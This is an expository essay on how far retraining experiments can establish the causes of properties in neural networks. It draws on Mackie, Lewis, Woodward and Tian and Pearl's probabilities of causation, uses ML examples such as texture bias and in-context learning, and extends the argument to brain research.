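A retraining experiment with enough seeds and the right controls measures how often networks have the property when trained with some factor X and how often they have it when trained without X. The conclusion researchers can draw depends on whether they removed X from the original recipe or added it to a recipe that lacked it.

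| Change | Result | What it supports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove X | The property disappears | X was needed, given the rest of the recipe | Networks trained in rooms without echoes lost the precedence effect |
| Remove X | The property stays | X was not needed, though it may still have caused the property in the original networks | A language model still learned from examples after researchers blocked most of its copying |
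| Add X | The property appears | X is enough, given the rest of the recipe | GPT-4o became misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code |
| Add X | The property doesn't appear | X is not enough here, though it may be one of several things needed | Networks that learned to detect faces showed no inversion effect |

A retraining contrast shows the effect of a change only given the rest of the recipe. For example, training on bursty sequences led to in-context learning in transformers but not in recurrent networks with as many weights.

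Removing something from a training run also changes something else. If researchers drop the task of telling faces apart, the network needs another task, and if they delete documents, it trains on other documents or on fewer. "X was needed" therefore means that the property did not appear with the particular substitute used. A model trained without medical articles might still learn medicine if biology textbooks replaced them.

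The table applies only if the experimenters changed X and nothing else that matters. *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention* (Woodward, 1997) sets out what this requires. The change in X must come entirely from the intervention. The intervention must affect the property only through X. This condition fails if deleting documents also shortens training. The intervention must also not be correlated with other causes of the property. This condition fails if the team tunes the learning rate only for the new recipe.

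### Causes that are neither necessary nor sufficient

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, starts from a house fire that investigators blame on a short circuit. The short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have set the house alight. It was not sufficient either, because nothing would have burned without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place. But the short circuit, the flammable material and the missing sprinkler were sufficient together, and the other two would not have started a fire without the short circuit. Mackie calls such a factor an *INUS condition*, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. In the simplest form, a factor $A$ is an INUS condition of a property $P$ if

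$$P \iff (A \text{ and } B) \text{ or } C,$$

where $B$ stands for the other things that $A$ needs, $C$ stands for all the other ways in which $P$ can come about, and neither $A$ nor $B$ is enough alone.

In the imagined map of duck networks, reliance on water began at 90% pond photographs for sharp pictures and at 60% for tiny ones. Suppose 70% of a team's photographs show water and the network's first layer shrinks every picture. The shrinking is then an INUS condition for reliance on water. It is not sufficient alone, because the network would not rely on water if no ducks were photographed near any. It is a necessary part of this combination, because 70% would not be enough with sharp pictures. The combination is sufficient but not necessary, because water in 95% of the photographs would make the network rely on water without any shrinking.

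If this team retrains its networks on sharp pictures, the reliance on water disappears, and the team reports that shrinking was necessary for that reliance. A second team, whose photographs show water 95% of the time, runs the same experiment and reports that shrinking makes no difference. Each team's conclusion is correct for its own training recipe.

Mackie handles such cases with the idea of a *causal field*, the range of cases within which someone is looking for a difference. Someone may ask why a man has skin cancer now when he did not have it before, and exposure to radiation may be the answer. Or they may ask why he has it when other men exposed to the same radiation do not. Radiation can't be the answer then, because all the men in the field were exposed to it. This makes the research on texture bias look less contradictory. Geirhos and colleagues varied the pictures and kept the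 usual cropping, so the pictures could turn out to be the cause but the cropping could not. Hermann and colleagues varied the cropping, so in their experiments it could.

Mackie also points out that people can know something is a cause without being able to list the other conditions that combine with it to produce the effect. So an experiment comparing two recipes can establish a cause even when nobody knows the full set of conditions. But he usually assumes that some full set determines the outcome. For a network, this set has to include the seed, because the same recipe often gives the property with one seed and not with another.

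### When another cause takes over

X may have caused a property even if the property survives the removal of X. The philosopher David Lewis analysed causes as events without which the effect would not have happened, but he returned over decades to cases in which the effect would have happened without its cause. In one of them, from *Causation as Influence* (Lewis, 2004), Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's flies through the place where the bottle used to be. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's throw, but her throw broke it. Lewis calls her throw the *preempting cause* and Billy's the *backup*.

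Training text can contain backups too. A language model trained without examples such as "the keys to the cabinet are here" may still learn verb agreement from other sentences, but those examples may have taught agreement to a model that did see them.

Lewis (1973), in *Causation*, suggested looking at the steps between cause and effect. Even if the effect does not depend directly on the cause, it may depend on an event in between that does. Researchers can look for such steps in saved checkpoints. Suppose the original model learned the agreement rule soon after it was first trained on the sentences about keys, while the model trained without them learned the rule much later. That would suggest that the sentences caused the original model to learn the rule, and that a slower backup cause took their place in the second model. If both models learned the rule at the same pace, the checkpoints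 would not provide this evidence.

The steps don't settle every case, as Lewis later came to think. Suppose a major and a sergeant both shout "Advance!" at the same moment. The soldiers obey the higher rank, so they advance because of the major, even if nothing interrupted the effect of the sergeant's order. To find out whose order counts, someone would have to get the two to give different orders, just as the conflict pictures set shape against texture.

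In other cases, neither cause comes first. Mackie mentions a firing squad that shoots a man, with two bullets passing through his heart at once. People hesitate to say that either bullet killed him, though the two together certainly did. The eight attention heads that Singh and colleagues studied are a milder example. Any one of them could learn the task alone, so no particular head was needed.

Removing one factor at a time can badly underestimate the effects of factors that can substitute for each other. Suppose 90% of networks have a property when trained with factors A and B, 88% when only A is removed, 85% when only B is removed, and 10% when both are removed. Removing A alone lowers the rate by 2 points and removing B alone lowers it by 5, but removing both lowers it by 80. Detecting this requires training networks without both factors, and testing every combination of ten factors would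 require 1,024 training setups.

Biologists run into this problem when they disable genes. When they temporarily block the product of a zebrafish gene called *egfl7*, the embryos develop defective blood vessels. But most fish with a mutation that permanently disables the gene look normal. Only the mutants increase the activity of related genes, which biologists call *genetic compensation*.

The temporary block is like a lesion in a trained network, which leaves no time to adjust, and the mutation is like retraining without X. Networks probably compensate more readily than fish, because training adjusts the weights in whatever way lowers the loss. A lesion can therefore do great harm even when retraining without the same part does none, as with the single-head networks.

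Such a mismatch can have causes other than compensation. A chemical that blocks one gene may also disturb others, and a lesion may expose later layers to patterns of activity they never received in training. Compensation can take time, as it did when researchers blocked the misalignment features.

### How often was the cause needed?

Most contrasts don't give all-or-nothing results. Suppose 90% of networks trained with X have the property and 30% of those trained without it do. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define three quantities that say more precisely what such rates mean. Applied to networks, they are:

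- The *probability of necessity* is the chance that a network trained with X that has the property would have lacked it without X.
- The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that a network trained without X that lacks the property would have had it with X.
- The *probability of necessity and sufficiency* is the chance that a network would have the property with X and lack it without X.

If every seed has a fixed outcome with X and a fixed outcome without it, each seed belongs to one of four groups, and the two rates limit how large the groups can be. The table shows the two extremes.

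| What a seed gives | If X never prevents the property | If X prevents it as often as the rates allow |
|---|---|---|
| The property only with X | 60% | 70% |
| The property with or without X | 30% | 20% |
| The property only without X | 0% | 10% |
| The property in neither case | 10% | 0% |

In both columns, 90% of seeds give the property with X and 30% give it without. X is therefore both necessary and sufficient in 60% to 70% of runs. To get the probability of necessity, divide this by the 90% that have the property with X, which gives 0.67 to 0.78. Dividing it by the 70% that lack the property without X gives a probability of sufficiency between 0.86 and 1. With $p_A$ for the rate with X and $p_B$ for the rate without it, the general rule is

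$$\max(0,\; p_A - p_B) \;\le\; \text{PNS} \;\le\; \min(p_A,\; 1 - p_B),$$

where PNS is the probability of necessity and sufficiency. Tian and Pearl show that no analysis can narrow these bounds without further assumptions or further data.

They also note that courts have often held a product responsible for an illness when it at least doubles the risk. If $p_A$ is more than twice $p_B$, the probability of necessity is above one half, so the harm was more likely than not due to the product. Here the ratio is 3, so the lower bound is 0.67.

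If X never prevents the property, the left-hand column is correct, so the probability of necessity is exactly 0.67 and that of sufficiency exactly 0.86. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) warns that this assumption may fail in practice, and it is doubtful for neural networks. The content of photographs of ducks on ponds is very unlikely to discourage reliance on water, but any change to the data alters the whole training run, so some seeds may lose the property by accident. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows that knowing part of the causal structure can also narrow the bounds.

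By the same rule, X may affect individual networks even when the contrast is zero. If half of the networks trained with X have the property, and so do half of those trained without it, the probability of necessity and sufficiency could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5. X may do nothing, or it may produce the property in half of the seeds and prevent it in the other half.

The bounds also leave out sampling error in the two rates. If the 90% and 30% come from 20 networks each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.12, so an approximate 95% interval for the lower bound of 0.60 runs from 0.36 to 0.84.

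### One network or networks of its kind

"Ponds in the photographs cause networks to rely on water" is less definite than it sounds. Lewis lists several readings of such general claims. This one could mean that ponds cause the reliance in some networks, that they cause it in every network trained on such pictures, or that every network with the habit got it from ponds. A reliable difference between two rates supports the first reading only. (The dispute over whether grid cells "can emerge" or "tend to emerge" also turned on how much such a claim covers.)

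The difference matters to anyone who wants to know why one particular network behaves as it does. In the example with rates of 90% and 30%, between 22% and 33% of the networks that were trained with X and have the property would have had it without X.

X can also make the property more likely without causing it in a particular network. In another of Lewis's examples, two terrorists put unreliable bombs on two different flights. Only one bomb goes off, and a newspaper runs the headline "Airline bomb disaster". The bomb that failed made that headline more likely but did not cause it. Likewise, pond photographs and heavy shrinking may each raise the share of networks that rely on water, even if one of them played no part in making a particular network do so.

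Woodward avoids these difficulties by explaining only general facts, such as the average of some quantity in a population. A retraining contrast measures this kind of fact. Drawing a conclusion about one member of the population requires extra information about that member.

Tian and Pearl's made-up legal case shows how much the extra information can matter. Mr A chose to take a drug and died, and his family sues the maker. In a randomised trial, 16 of 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 of 1,000 without it, which makes the drug look almost harmless. But among patients who chose for themselves, 2 of the 1,000 who took the drug died, and 28 of the 1,000 who refused it. At the trial's rate of 14 deaths per 1,000 without the drug, about 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none had taken it. The 28 deaths among those who refused it already account for that total. So neither of the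 two people who died after taking the drug would have died without it, which means the drug killed Mr A.

A public network is more like Mr A than like a patient in the trial, because its developers chose its recipe for reasons that may be related to the property. For example, a company may add safety training because an early version behaved badly. In controlled runs, experimenters choose the recipe independently of the network's other features, so the rates from those runs don't automatically apply to the company's model.

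### Is a rerun with the same seed a twin?

A patient can't both take a drug and not take it. Networks seem to avoid this problem, because researchers can train a second network without X, using the same starting weights and the same data in the same order. The second network would then show what the first would have been like without X.

Lewis's account of counterfactuals supports part of this idea. To imagine the world without some event, he keeps history unchanged until just before the event and then lets it diverge. In training, this means restarting from the last checkpoint before X was introduced. If X was present from the first step, the two runs share only their starting weights.

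A retraining experiment may change the starting values or the batches as well as what researchers meant to change. A network with a different number of layers has different weights, so the same seed gives it different starting values. If researchers delete a document without replacing it, every later batch may contain different text. The OLMo 2 experiments avoid changing later batches by replacing each deleted document with one of equal length.

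The harder problem is that small differences can grow. Suppose two runs differ only in the eighth decimal place of one weight, and the gap between them doubles every 100 steps. After 27 doublings, or 2,700 steps, the gap is more than 100 million times as large. Real gaps don't grow this regularly, but they can become large, as they did in the repeated OLMo 2 and Pythia runs.

A single rerun without X mixes the effect of X with the effect of disturbing the run in any way. Tian and Pearl's calculation assumes that everything else that determines the outcome is the same in the real and imagined cases. In training, this includes rounding errors that nobody recorded.

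The remedy is to do many reruns, and to perturb the runs that use the original recipe as well. Researchers retrain a network that has the property ten times with X and ten times without, always from its original seed but with a tiny random change to the starting weights each time. If all ten runs with X have the property and none of the runs without X do, then X was very probably needed for this network to have it.

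If the reruns only reproduce the general rates, 90% with X and 30% without, knowing the seed doesn't help predict the property. Each rerun is then an independent draw from the networks of its kind, so the chance that a network has the property with X while its twin lacks it without X is $0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63$. The probability of necessity is $0.63/0.9 = 0.7$ for every network, and the question of what this particular network would have been like without X has only a statistical answer.

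A check that takes less compute uses only the recipe with X. Two networks from different seeds agree about the property $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$ of the time. If slightly disturbed reruns of the same seed also agree about 82% of the time, pairing by seed achieves nothing. If they nearly always agree, pairing gives a usable twin. The result probably varies by property. In BERT, gender bias depended partly on the pre-training seed, while a very small disturbance may change the answer to a single test question.

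### Does a cause explain anything without its mechanism?

A drug trial can show that a drug cures people without showing how. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) uses this case to illustrate why many philosophers think an explanation must describe the parts of a system and the steps by which they produce the result, not just name a cause. Some apply this standard very strictly. The philosopher Carl Craver considers the classic model of the nerve impulse a sketch of a mechanism because it included channels that open and close in the cell's membrane but did not identify the molecules that open them. By this standard, "the pond photographs made the network rely on water" is barely an explanation.

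Woodward takes the opposite view, that a claim explains something if we can use it to answer a range of questions about what would have happened had things been different. The formula for the electric field around a charged wire shows how the field would change with more charge or at a greater distance, and the law it is derived from shows what would happen if someone bent the wire into a circle. The claim has to stay true when someone intervenes. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" fails this test, because putting another coin in the pocket won't turn it into a dime.

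A retraining contrast passes the interventionist test for causation because researchers intervened on training and the networks changed. But a comparison of two recipes can be used to answer only one question about what would happen under different training, so the explanation is thin. The series of nine networks that saw verbs between 1 and 10,000 times covers more of these questions, and a formula that predicts the step at which networks switch from one solver to another covers many more. Even critics of the strict interventionist view can agree that these results differ in depth. Woodward (2023), in *Notes to Causation and Manipulability*, allows that someone might argue that underlying laws and mechanisms give a better account of what claims like "the drug causes recovery" mean.

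For retraining, the difference matters when someone wants to predict the effect of an untested change. For example, the pronoun swaps in Pythia's training text couldn't show whether the model's links between men and certain jobs had weakened or the model had just become more likely to output "she". Training on text in which "she" is more common overall but never appears near the name of a job would lower the measured bias only if the model had just become more likely to output "she".

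But training on the imagined text would decide between these explanations without anyone having to look inside the network. Finer contrasts can recover part of the mechanism, which brings Woodward's standard and the mechanists' standard closer than their dispute suggests.

Retraining experiments can't fully explain why a network has a property. The Stanford entry describes the philosopher Wesley Salmon's distinction between a thing's causal history and what it consists of, and retraining investigates only the history. Finding the dozen units that respond to water doesn't explain how the photographs produced the habit. That requires an account of how training strengthened those units step by step, and the clamping experiments on induction heads come closest to giving one.

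### From networks to brains

According to Thompson, critics in neuroscience often say that modelling a brain with a deep network replaces one black box with another. A network trained to classify sounds may predict activity in the auditory cortex better than any model built by hand, but its features came from training, so nobody knows what they represent. Thompson replies that whether a network is opaque depends on the question. Researchers can read every weight in it and know exactly what function it computes.

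Retraining suits questions that can be answered without understanding a network's internal workings. For example, researchers can learn that training in noise makes networks resemble listeners without knowing what any unit does. But they can't assume that the same cause operates in the brain.

Applying a retraining contrast to brains assumes that a brain is like a random draw from the trained networks. Suppose 90% of networks trained to tell faces apart have some human-like property, against 30% of networks trained on other tasks. Under that assumption, finding the property in people would multiply the odds that their vision is tuned for telling faces apart by $0.9/0.3 = 3$. A prior probability of 50% would rise to 75%, and one of 10% would rise to 25%. But a brain is not a random draw from these networks, and it may have acquired the property in a way that no tested network did. Training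 more kinds of network on other tasks makes this less likely but can't rule it out.

Grujičić and Illari, in *Using deep neural networks and similarity metrics*, see progress in predicting and controlling the brain, but not yet a causal explanation of how it recognises objects. They examine two studies that go beyond comparing activity patterns. In one, Bashivan and colleagues used a network to design pictures for monkeys. Some drove chosen sites in the visual cortex beyond the highest activity that natural images had typically produced, and others were meant to excite one site and keep the rest quiet. In the other, Sexton and Love replaced a layer of a network with recorded brain activity. The evidence leaves open which parts of the brain carry out which operations, and different measures of similarity single out different mechanisms.

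The most convincing cases are those where researchers can make the same change in animals and in networks. For example, they scrambled the retinal waves for networks and the films for young rats. These two experiments differ in many details, and their effects could have different causes. But the rat experiment provides evidence about animals that training more networks could not.
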